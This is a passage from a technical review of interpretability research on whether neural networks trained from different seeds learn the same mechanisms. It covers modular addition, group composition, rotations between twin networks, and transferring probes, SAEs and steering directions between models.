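The clean Pizza networks have constant attention, while the clean Clock network has learned attention. Attention rate, width and depth are parts of a network's architecture, so the phase diagrams mainly show that changing the architecture changes the algorithm, whereas twins have the same architecture.

Zhong and colleagues offer little evidence about seeds alone. They name both seeds and architectures as sources of different behaviour but do not separate the two. Their clearest example is a very wide standard transformer, with width 1,024 and an attention rate of 1. After "several tries" they obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which meets their definition of a Pizza. They do not report how many tries they made or what the other networks learned, so the example shows only that a standard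 transformer can learn a Pizza. They also trained simpler networks without attention. One design was more likely than the others to produce non-circular embeddings, which suggests that the solution varied between runs of that design, but they did not work out what those networks compute.

Yip and colleagues tested this more directly by training 151 constant-attention transformers with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron took its input from a circle and wrote its output to a circle of the same frequency. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons broke this pattern. Among those 100 networks, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the circles. Most networks had three to five frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values. The seed changed the training pairs as well as the initial weights, so the networks did not have identical training data, but most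 of them still seem to share one mechanism.

Two networks trained on modular addition rarely learn the same set of circles. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because k and 59 − k give the same circle traversed in opposite directions. If two networks each drew four frequencies at random, they would have none in common about 53% of the time and all four in common about once in 24,000 times.

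The evidence for standard transformers comes from *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), in which Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained hundreds of networks with each of four architectures. Only the standard transformers spanned a wide range between the extremes on the two measures that Zhong and colleagues introduced. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute a network's place in this range to how well its frequencies complement one another and whether its neurons respond most strongly to pairs with a = b. The seed can thus make a standard transformer look more like a Pizza or more like a Clock, but the paper describes a range of values, not two separate groups. None of these experiments compares twins where one is a clean Clock and the other a clean Pizza.

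### The reply that both are one abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They compare the pair to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. They propose that the shared algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

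The theorem allows one to replace a calculation with a large modulus by several with smaller ones, provided that the smaller numbers have no common factor. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 5 + 9 on the dial from two smaller sums:

1. Divide by 3 and keep the remainders. 5 leaves 2 and 9 leaves 0, so the answer leaves 2. It must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
2. Divide by 4 and keep the remainders. 5 and 9 both leave 1, so the answer leaves 2. It must be 2, 6 or 10.
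3. Find the number on both lists, which is 2.

A network can do the same with circles. On the 12-hour dial, a circle with frequency 4 puts 2, 5, 8 and 11 at a single point, so a number's position on it gives only the remainder after division by 3. A circle with frequency 3 puts 2, 6 and 10 at a single point and gives the remainder after division by 4. If a network adds the Clock scores from these two circles for 5 + 9, the answer 2 gets a total of 2 and no other answer gets more than 1, so adding the scores has the same effect as comparing the lists.

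Because a prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, no circle puts different numbers at the same point. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace exact lists with approximate ones, which they call approximate cosets. On a circle with frequency 15, moving four numbers ahead turns the angle by 15 × 4 = 60 steps of a 59th of a circle, or one full turn plus one step. The numbers c, c ± 4, c ± 8 and so on lie close together, and neurons tuned to c respond to them almost as strongly as to c. On a circle with frequency 12, the numbers closest to c are c ± 5 and c ± 10.

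Each circle then gives every answer a score, and the sum favours the answer that scores high on all of them. The answer four places from the right one scores 0.99 on the circle with frequency 15 but only 0.39 on the circle with frequency 12. Two circles are not enough to give the right answer a clear lead, though, because the answer 20 places away scores 0.86 and 0.91 on them. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. If the number of frequencies m exceeds the natural logarithm of p, which is about 4.1 for p = 59, there is about an even chance that the right answer leads every other by at least 0.15m. The calculation relies on approximations and assumes that all circles contribute equally, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow logarithmically for moduli up to several thousand.

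McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on constant-attention transformers, standard transformers and networks without attention. In every design, the input to most first-layer neurons fitted a cosine in a plus a cosine in b with the same frequency. Across a large grid of training settings, with ten seeds for each, many networks kept their perfect accuracy when the fitted curves replaced the neurons' inputs. Deeper layers in transformers also needed a term that depends directly on a + b, as in the Clock.

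McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the solutions that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. Zhong and colleagues looked for circles by plotting pairs of the main directions in the embeddings. If the two directions come from circles of different frequencies, the plot shows a looping curve even though both circles are present. McCracken and colleagues worked through one network in which every non-circular plot arose this way. If this holds generally, many networks that the phase diagrams exclude may be ordinary circular ones.

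The claim that the networks learn a single algorithm has weaknesses. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons respond only to approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that this holds for any neuron that follows a cosine curve. The theorem applies equally to Clocks and Pizzas, so it cannot show that they are alike in any other way. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. In 100,000 networks trained with p = 91, which is 7 × 13, every frequency appeared about equally often, as it did with the prime 89. Networks with p = 66 did use frequencies that match its factors more often. McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets because of the even spread. It could equally show that these networks do not decompose the problem and only add up scores from a handful of nearly arbitrary frequencies, avoiding some combinations such as 2 with 4.

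The number of frequencies depends on the architecture too. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every possible frequency rather than a few. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces the number, and they say they don't know why.

### The shape of the representations

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a claim that is more specific than the abstract algorithm. They grouped all the first-layer neurons of one frequency and examined the shape that the neurons' inputs form over all pairs of numbers. If the Clock description were right, a standard transformer should produce a circle, because every pair with the same sum should land on the same point. A Pizza should produce a filled disc, because the midpoint of two points on a circle can lie anywhere inside it.

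Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In each, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points filled the disc in nearly the same way. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as characteristic of a Pizza. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus keeps the two circles separate, and adding their coordinates flattens it into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four architectures compute the same map from torus to circle in different ways and that the Clock of Zhong and colleagues does not occur naturally in practice.

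The measurements by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. A network whose scores depended only on the sum of the two embeddings would have a gradient symmetricity of 1, so the published Clock network, at 0.33, must do more than average points. They describe the gap between constant-attention and standard transformers as small on the older measures, but in their statistical comparison the gap in gradient symmetricity counts as a "very strong difference". They also found that a few neurons in the standard transformers carry a component that depends directly on a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak form of multiplication. The standard transformer may therefore use mostly the Pizza algorithm with some of the Clock algorithm added, which would fit the gradual boundary in the phase diagrams.

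### What turns on the level of description

The disagreement partly concerns how much detail a description must include before it counts as an algorithm.

| Level of description | Clock and Pizza | Two seeds of one architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all inputs | Same | Same |
| Overall plan: add cosine scores from several frequencies | Same | Same in most networks that researchers have examined |
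| Steps on one circle | Multiply coordinates, or average and double; trained networks may mix the two | Mostly the same with constant attention; a range with learned attention |
| Choice of frequencies | Can differ | Usually differs |

McCracken and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They place the solution they describe as shared across networks at the level of the problem. On that reading, the Clock and the Pizza could still differ in procedure, which is where Zhong and colleagues located the difference. Like the two sorting programs described earlier, a pure Clock and a pure Pizza are different algorithms that hold different information while running. The Clock produces a point that depends only on the sum, while the Pizza's midpoint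 also depends on the distance between the two numbers.

The more detailed description helps researchers predict how a network will behave after they change it. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The same change to the standard transformer produced errors that did not depend on a − b. The abstract algorithm describes both networks but does not predict these error patterns.

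When transferring a probe between two networks trained with the same architecture and data, the choice of frequencies matters more than whether the networks follow the same steps. A probe that reads a number's position on the circle with frequency 17 won't work on a network that learned only frequencies 5, 8 and 25, even if both networks use the same algorithm. A researcher who knows the algorithm could still look for circles and expect to find only a few. Modular addition is one case of group composition, and other groups have a wider range of components that a network might learn, depending on its seed.

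## The view that the seed picks from a shared family of solutions

Chughtai and colleagues studied group composition, a large family of related tasks for which mathematics gives a complete list of the components a network could use. This let them train many networks and check which of these components each one had learned. Nearly everything they found was on the list, but the components varied from run to run, and they based their case for weak universality on this evidence.

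### Groups and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave all others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers used in modular addition form a group. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which are the movements that leave it looking the same, also form a group. They are doing nothing, turning the triangle by 120° or 240°, and flipping it over one of the three lines that run through a corner and the centre.

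Here ab means "first b, then a", and the corners of an equilateral triangle are numbered 1, 2 and 3 anticlockwise, with corner 1 on the right. Let r be the anticlockwise turn by 120° and s the flip over the horizontal line through corner 1. Then rs is the flip over the line through corner 3, while sr is the flip over the line through corner 2, so the order of the moves matters.

A representation assigns each element a square matrix so that multiplying matrices follows the group's rule, R(a)R(b) = R(ab). For the triangle, one can use the 2 × 2 matrices that move the points of the plane. With a semicolon between rows, they include

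R(r) = [−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5] and R(s) = [1, 0; 0, −1].

Their product is [−0.5, 0.87; 0.87, 0.5], which is the matrix of the flip rs.

Another representation, called the sign, assigns 1 to the three turns (counting "do nothing" as a turn by 0°) and −1 to the three flips. Every representation of a finite group can be built from a finite list of irreducible ones, which cannot be broken down further. The triangle's symmetries have three irreducible representations: the two just described and a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. In modular addition, each frequency is one irreducible representation, whose matrices are turns of a circle.

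### Scoring answers by the trace

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compose a and b in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices R(a) and R(b).
2. Multiply them to get R(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace of R(ab)R(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The matrix in the last step equals R(abc⁻¹). If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest trace of any element. For the triangle, that trace is 2. If the question is rs, a wrong flip as c leaves a turn by 120° or 240°, which has trace −1, and a turn as c leaves a flip, which has trace 0.

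| Candidate answer to rs | Two-dimensional score | Sign score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flip rs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Each of the other two flips | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the three turns | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two-dimensional representation can solve the task alone. The sign representation cannot, because when the right answer is a flip, it gives all three flips the same score. Adding it to the two-dimensional representation increases the right answer's lead over the turns. So a network can use one representation or add up several. In modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score that the Clock computes.

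### Which representations the networks learned

Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. S5 has six nontrivial irreducible representations: the sign, two with four dimensions (the standard and the sign-standard, which is the standard multiplied by the sign), two with five and one with six. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a network made only of feed-forward layers, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs of elements.

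In the network they studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the answer scores. When they replaced the scores with this approximation, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70%. When they removed the standard representation's R(ab) from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

They then trained 50 networks on S5 with different seeds. The sign and standard representations appeared most often, the sign-standard and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and the six-dimensional one never. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. They also trained perceptrons and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, S6 (the reorderings of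 six objects) and A5 (the 60 reorderings in S5 whose sign is 1). The table lists the representations that some of these networks learned, in the order they appeared. Representations without names are labelled by dimension.

| Seed | S5, perceptron | S5, transformer | A5, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, sign-standard, standard, 5a | sign, sign-standard | 3a, 3b |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, sign-standard | 3a, 3b |
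| 3 | sign, standard, 5b | sign, standard | 5a, 3b, 3a |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard | standard |

The first and fourth A5 transformers have no representation in common, although both have a test loss below 0.0000002. On addition modulo 113, each of the four transformers learned three or four of the 56 frequencies, and no two shared any frequency except 56.

Transformers generally learned fewer representations than perceptrons, although they had more parameters. The four perceptrons trained on addition modulo 113 learned between 10 and 15. Some of these may not be separate choices, because Chughtai and colleagues counted a representation even if it contributed very little to the scores. One perceptron trained modulo 118 is listed with twelve frequencies, six of which are double the other six. Yip and colleagues found the same kind of doubling in their transformers, where neurons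 responded weakly at twice their main frequency. Counting each pair once leaves six, still more than the three to five that the transformers learned on that task.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the selection of representations is partly arbitrary. They had expected networks to learn the simplest representations that solve the task, measured by dimension, and the one-dimensional sign representation did consistently come first in S5. But networks often learned five-dimensional representations when four-dimensional ones would have been enough. They also learned the standard representation more often than the sign-standard, which has the same dimension and performs better for a given total size of weights. The researchers allowed that a better measure of simplicity might exist.

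### The rival account based on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation, where the matrices are 1 and −1.

Their account relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. In the triangle group, the two elements that leave corner 1 in place form a subgroup. Each of its three cosets contains the two elements that send corner 1 to a particular corner. Neurons in the trained networks responded in nearly the same way to all elements of the same coset.

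For example, a neuron can help determine whether xy sends corner 1 to corner 2. The element y acts first and sends corner 1 to some corner k, so xy sends corner 1 to corner 2 only if x then sends k to corner 2. The neuron gives each corner a number, then takes the number of the corner that x sends to 2 and subtracts the number of the corner to which y sends 1. If the two corners are the same, the result is zero and the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active, xy cannot send corner 1 to corner 2, and the output weights lower the scores of answers that do. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every answer but one.

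The answer scores don't easily distinguish the two accounts. A network could score each candidate c by the number of corners that ab and c send to the same place. The right answer would score 3 and the others 1 or 0, which is the trace score plus 1 in each case. Stander and colleagues proved that such counts correlate with traces more generally, so the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues measured are also consistent with a network that never multiplies matrices.

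Another prediction of the coset account is that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. A single ReLU neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative as well as when it is zero, so it fails to detect some cases it should. The replacement did reduce the loss in the S5 networks. More than 99% of neurons met the team's loosest test of coset behaviour. When the team removed the S5 neurons that failed it, 126 of the 128 networks kept their accuracy, and the other two scored 98% and 99%.

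The dispute affects what counts as a difference between two seeds. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so subgroups and representations do not correspond one to one. Stander and colleagues observed that circuits built from one particular subgroup used different representations in different runs. These networks learned different circuits if circuits are classified by representation, but the same circuit if they are classified by subgroup.

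### A circuit that has both properties

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that all the networks they examined fitted both descriptions, since each neuron used a single representation and was nearly constant on cosets. But neither description fully explained how the neurons combine. The paper proposed a circuit built around a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the triangle, these are the three arrows from the centre to the corners. A turn or a flip moves each arrow onto another or leaves it in place.

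The circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of arrows, which makes nine for the triangle. Each tests one statement of the form "xy sends corner j to corner i", as described above. Let corners 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 1, 0 and −1, and let the question again be rs. The three neurons for true statements are inactive. Of the other six, "2 to 2" is active with strength 2, and "2 to 3" and "3 to 2" are active with strength 1. Each active neuron subtracts its strength from the scores of the answers that fit its statement and adds half its strength to the scores of the others. The right answer fits none of the three statements and scores 2, while r and the turn by 240° score 0.5 and the remaining three answers score −1. These six scores occur for every question, because an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right one.

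Wu and colleagues used this regularity to test the explanation. For each of 100 networks trained on S5, a program built an idealised version that follows the circuit exactly. A single run of the idealised network is enough to find the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. The program then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. This gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for about half. A similar test based on the coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network, though they cautioned that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation.

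Many of the networks without a guarantee differed from the circuit in identifiable ways. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of arrows. In others, the neurons did not all use the same set of numbers, and these networks had larger weights and higher loss, as if training had stopped at a worse solution. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of their networks. The networks therefore share a broad family of solutions, but the seed can also determine whether a network builds a complete circuit.

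Their explanation also accounts for the networks' preference for the standard representation. The smallest suitable set of vectors for this representation has five members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for the sign-standard representation has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations of S5 by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by how often Chughtai and colleagues saw them. Networks may therefore favour simple representations after all, if simplicity means needing few neurons.

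### How much the seed decides

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for a simplified case, a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU and is trained on every pair. From random initial weights, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (counting a representation and its mirror image, or conjugate, as one). If the order of combination doesn't matter, as in modular addition, each neuron keeps the representation that was strongest in it at the start, and every representation is equally likely to be the one it keeps.

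This lottery happens in each neuron, so its effect on the whole network depends on the number of neurons. Suppose 512 neurons each draw one of the 56 frequencies available modulo 113. Fewer than one network in a hundred would miss any frequency, so two such networks would almost always have the same frequencies and differ only in which neurons hold which. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues, which were trained on only part of the table and with a penalty on large weights, kept far fewer frequencies. The seed therefore determines which frequencies a network has only when something else in training limits how many it keeps.

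The seed may also have less influence than the random draw suggests. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the multiplication table of S5 to calculate which representations could solve the task with the fewest dimensions. The standard and the sign-standard tie, with 16 of the 120 dimensions each. When the team confined a network's embeddings to such a space, the network learned to answer unseen pairs after about 150 training steps instead of 64,050. When they confined the embeddings to representations that do not distinguish all the elements, accuracy levelled off near a limit they had calculated beforehand. This is stronger evidence for the family than finding its members in trained networks, because the team calculated the candidates first and then used them to change the outcome.

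In 20 ordinary runs, the same one of the two tied candidates won every time, regardless of which had the larger share of the initial embeddings. A random start gives each a share of about 0.133. Raising the losing candidate's share to 0.15 made it win in three of ten runs, and 0.18 made it win in all ten. Jeong and colleagues do not know why the default is stable. The winner is the representation in the circuits that Stander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues described, so the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a plausible reason, although nobody has tested whether it is the reason. The result covers one small design, and the default may not carry over to other architectures, since two of the four S5 transformers in the table above learned the sign-standard and not the standard.

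### Reading an unfamiliar twin

If this view is right, a researcher who receives a new network trained on S5 already knows its possible parts. To find out which ones it contains, the researcher can compute the six tables of traces and compare them with the network's answer scores, or measure how much of the embeddings falls within each representation's dimensions. Neither method requires reverse-engineering the network from scratch. However, examining a single network is a poor way to compile the list of possible parts. The first S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed contained two of the six representations, and they found three others only when they trained more networks.

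In group composition, the list comes from a theorem, but there is no such theorem for language models. Researchers would have to assemble a list by reverse-engineering the same behaviour in models trained from many seeds, as Chughtai and colleagues recommend. They suggest that this could matter for auditing models. An auditor with an incomplete list might look for every part on it, find some, and still miss the one responsible for a behaviour.

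Twins that have learned the same representation may still store it differently. If one network describes the triangle's plane with axes turned by 45° relative to the other's, the flip s changes from [1, 0; 0, −1] to [0, −1; −1, 0]. The trace and the scores that depend on it are 0 in both networks, but a probe trained to read the top-left entry would return 1 in one network and 0 in the other.

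## The view that twins differ mainly in coordinates

A researcher who knows the angle between the two networks' axes in that example can rotate the second network's matrices back by 45° and use the old probe on them. Some researchers think most differences between twins are of this kind. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so two training runs could learn the same features in the same arrangement and still end with spaces that are rotated relative to each other.

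If twins differ mainly in coordinates, probes and SAEs trained on one are easy to transfer to the other. A researcher runs the same texts through both networks, uses the paired activations to estimate the rotation from one activation space to the other, and applies that rotation to every probe and SAE. The same rotation has to work for all the features. A rotation can align any two directions, so aligning a single feature is no evidence that the networks are similar.

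### Finding the rotation

A network whose residual stream has only two dimensions might represent medical text by the direction (1, 0) and French text by (0, 1). Its twin might represent medical text by (0, 1) and French text by (−1, 0), which is the same arrangement rotated anticlockwise by 90°. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine of the two medical directions is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so by this measure they look unrelated.

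Without a correction, tools built for the first network give wrong results on the twin. A probe for French reads the second coordinate, so in the twin it responds to medical articles in English. Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Adding (1, 0) makes a text count as more medical in the first network but less French in the twin.

To find the turn, the researcher collects activations on the same texts and subtracts each network's average.

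| Text, compared with the average | First network | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| More medical | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Less medical | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| More French | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Less French | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Let X hold the first network's activations, with one row per text, and Y the twin's. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation R that brings Y as close as possible to X, by minimising the sum of squared differences ‖YR − X‖². (It also allows mirror reflections.) A rotation doesn't change the length of any row, so the sum is smallest when the rows of YR overlap most with the rows of X. That overlap depends on the data only through the matrix YᵀX, which records how each of the twin's coordinates varies with each of the first network's. Here it is

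YᵀX = [0, −2; 8, 0].

A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches along the axes. The best rotation keeps the turns and drops the stretch:

R = UVᵀ.

The overlap equals the sum of the stretch factors in Σ, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of VᵀRᵀU. That matrix is a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. Setting R = UVᵀ makes every diagonal entry equal 1, which maximizes the overlap.

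In the example, the stretch factors are 8 and 2, V is the identity matrix, and R = [0, −1; 1, 0]. Multiplying the twin's medical direction (0, 1) by R gives (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the first network's medical direction. Multiplying the twin's French direction (−1, 0) by R gives (0, 1), which also matches the first network's French direction.

### What a good or bad fit would mean

A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can align two networks only if both already arrange their inputs in the same way. Suppose one network trained on modular addition learned only the circle with frequency 1 on the 12-hour dial, and its twin learned only the circle with frequency 5. The numbers 1 and 2 are 30° apart in the first network and 150° apart in the twin, so no rotation can align the two. No other linear map can either, because the coordinates of the two circles are uncorrelated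 over the twelve numbers. YᵀX therefore contains only zeros, and the best linear prediction of one circle from the other is always zero. Since networks trained on modular addition rarely learn the same set of circles, the view is false for many such twins. Its supporters have to argue that language models have less freedom to differ in this way because they must represent far more about their inputs.

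A good fit by rotation would not show that two networks compute in the same way. Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute different functions but have matching similarity tables, and a rotation would align these almost perfectly too.

Researchers who only want to carry a tool across often use a looser method, ridge regression. It finds the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term penalises large entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with I the identity matrix. Besides turning, W can stretch some directions, shrink others and connect networks of different widths. For two networks 512 dimensions wide it has 262,144 free numbers, while a rotation has 130,816. A good ridge fit is therefore weaker evidence that two networks share a geometry.

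### Two-layer transformers and nine Pythia models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the strongest claim for rotations, that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. The smaller test uses two-layer transformers with about 104,000 parameters, which read strings of three kinds of brackets. At each position they output the current bracket, the number of open brackets and whether the string is still valid. Five of these networks share frozen input and output weights, and five others share no weights. The larger test uses nine public versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that differ in seed.

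McCann first trained a separate SAE on each network and compared the latents' decoder directions. In the later layers of the small transformers, at least 98% of the latents had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a latent in the other network's SAE. The share was as high in the middle layers of the Pythia models, where the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, but it dropped to 62% after the last layer. Researchers often take such numbers to mean that two models learned the same features.

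The next test was to run one network's activations through another network's SAE and measure the explained variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the average activation scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Average scores in the Pythia models ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across layers and were negative in every layer after the early ones. The lowest average in the small transformers was −6.56.

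A high match and a failed reconstruction can occur together because the 98% figure compares only decoders, while reconstruction also depends on the encoder. The encoder decides which latents are active by comparing the activation with a reading direction for each latent and setting negative results to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE trained on the first network might have one latent that reads (1, 0) and another that reads (0, 1). The twin's activation for French text is (−1, 0), which leaves both latents at zero, so the reconstruction loses the French feature. An SAE also adds a constant to every reconstruction, roughly the average activation of the network it was trained on. The twin has a different average, which can make the reconstruction worse than a guess.

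McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of networks and each layer, using one batch of text, and applied the old SAE to the rotated activations without retraining it. In the small transformers, the explained variance rose to between 0.965 and 0.990, and in those with shared input and output weights it came within 0.025 of its value on the network the SAE was trained on. In the Pythia models, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

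The rotations were large. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the sum of squared differences between the entries of R and those of the identity matrix is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries. In a random rotation the diagonal entries nearly cancel, so the distance, which is the square root of that sum, is about √(2d), or 32 for the Pythia models. The average over 56 fits was 31.99. The rotation angles also followed the distribution expected for random rotations. These tests rule out small rotations, but some very orderly transformations would also pass them, such as moving each coordinate to the next position. A further check ruled out plain reorderings of the coordinates. In *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), a post about the same work, McCann asks for scrutiny of the randomness claim above all.

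### What the rotation left unrepaired

The matching decoders are hard to explain if the two networks' features differ by a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, a randomly rotated direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the original, and the best of several thousand random candidates would reach only about 0.2. The second network's SAE should therefore have directions that look unrelated to the first's until someone rotates them back. McCann found an average above 0.9 with no rotation and does not explain it. One possible cause is that the SAEs all started from the same random directions and many latents moved little in training, in which case the match would be evidence more about the SAEs than about the networks. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the SAEs' starting values.

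The repaired reconstructions are also weaker evidence than they look. McCann generated random noise with the same mean and correlations as the activations, and the small transformers' SAEs reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can evidently reconstruct almost anything with the right mean and correlations. Fitting a rotation gives the twin's activations these statistics, so the score would be high even if individual latents responded to different things in the two networks.

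A more direct test is whether a latent responds to the same tokens in both networks. On the Pythia models, the average correlation between a latent's activity on one network and on its twin was below 0.1 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. The rotation revealed a good deal of agreement, but at most layers the majority of latents still behaved differently. Some of the remaining difference may come from the encoder, because a small misalignment can push a latent below its threshold.

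The parts of the small transformers also did not correspond. McCann aligned the weights of four networks with those of a fifth, searching over rotations and reorderings of heads and neurons, and then removed ten components one at a time. The damage from removing a component in one network correlated only loosely with the damage in another (0.52 to 0.69), although the networks' outputs were nearly identical. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the number of induction heads differed across four seeds of a small language model. Twins may therefore rely on different parts even if coordinates account for much of the difference between their activations.

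The paper's abstract claims more about steering than its experiments test. McCann built steering directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia model and added them unchanged to the others. There they disturbed the output between 1.8 and 10 times as much as in the original. The paper reports no results for rotated directions on these models, and the post lists it as a prediction that rotating them would help.

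One experiment compared two checkpoints from a single Pythia training run, taken at steps 3,000 and 143,000. At one layer, an SAE trained on one checkpoint failed on the other, with an explained variance of −0.86. Applying a rotation raised this to 0.73, and that rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations between seeds. Siblings start their later training from identical weights, so their spaces should be rotated much less. McCann cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on a base model worked on its chat version with only light retraining.

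All of this work comes from one independent author, McCann, and uses models that are tiny by current standards. McCann has not tested models with ten billion parameters or more, and says the account would be refuted at that scale if rotating the activations did not improve the reconstruction for a pair of models.

### Carrying directions between unrelated models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested looser maps between larger models that were not twins. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, which gave 110 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, they fitted a ridge map from the source's residual stream to the target's, built a tool in the source, carried it through the map and used it on the target.

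They carried three tools to the target model. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction ranks candidate answers to a question, and the sentiment probe separates positive reviews from negative ones. They scored each carried tool by its recovery, which is its effect as a share of the effect of the target's own tool. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests by default, 62% with its own refusal direction and 32% with a carried one. The carried direction adds 30 percentage points, half of the 60 that the model's own direction adds, so the recovery is 50%.

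With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the refusal direction recovered an average of 54%. When the team added 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the fitting texts, the average rose to 102%, although nobody had labelled the target's responses to these requests. Random directions, and random source directions carried through the same map, recovered at most 1%, so the effect was not just due to large changes in the model's activations. A map fitted only on arithmetic word problems recovered 2%.

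| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal direction | Correctness, ARC science questions | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −65% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and a few texts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 43% | 90% |
| Ordinary questions and all available texts of that kind | 102% | 88% | 98% |

A negative figure means the carried direction ranked answers worse than the target did with no tool. Some draws gave results well below the average. Of 500 runs with 16 requests of each kind, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect, but the worst recovered 44%.

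When the map was fitted with the extra requests, neither the difference in size between source and target nor whether they came from the same family mattered. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred the correctness and sentiment tools between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are siblings in the sense used here. From base to tuned model, the map fitted on ordinary questions already recovered 85% for TruthfulQA and 90% for sentiment, compared with averages of 72% and 81%, respectively, over the 40 pairs in which the tuned model did not come from the base model. Shared pretraining seems to help when the map is poor, although this evidence comes from only four pairs and one seed.

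The refusal result is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than the 102% suggests. When the texts used for fitting include harmful and harmless requests, the map learns where the target puts each group, so the transferred direction points from one group to the other. Any two models that separate the groups would pass this test. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could build the direction in the target from the same 32 requests, which recovers 97%, so the transfer saves no labelling.

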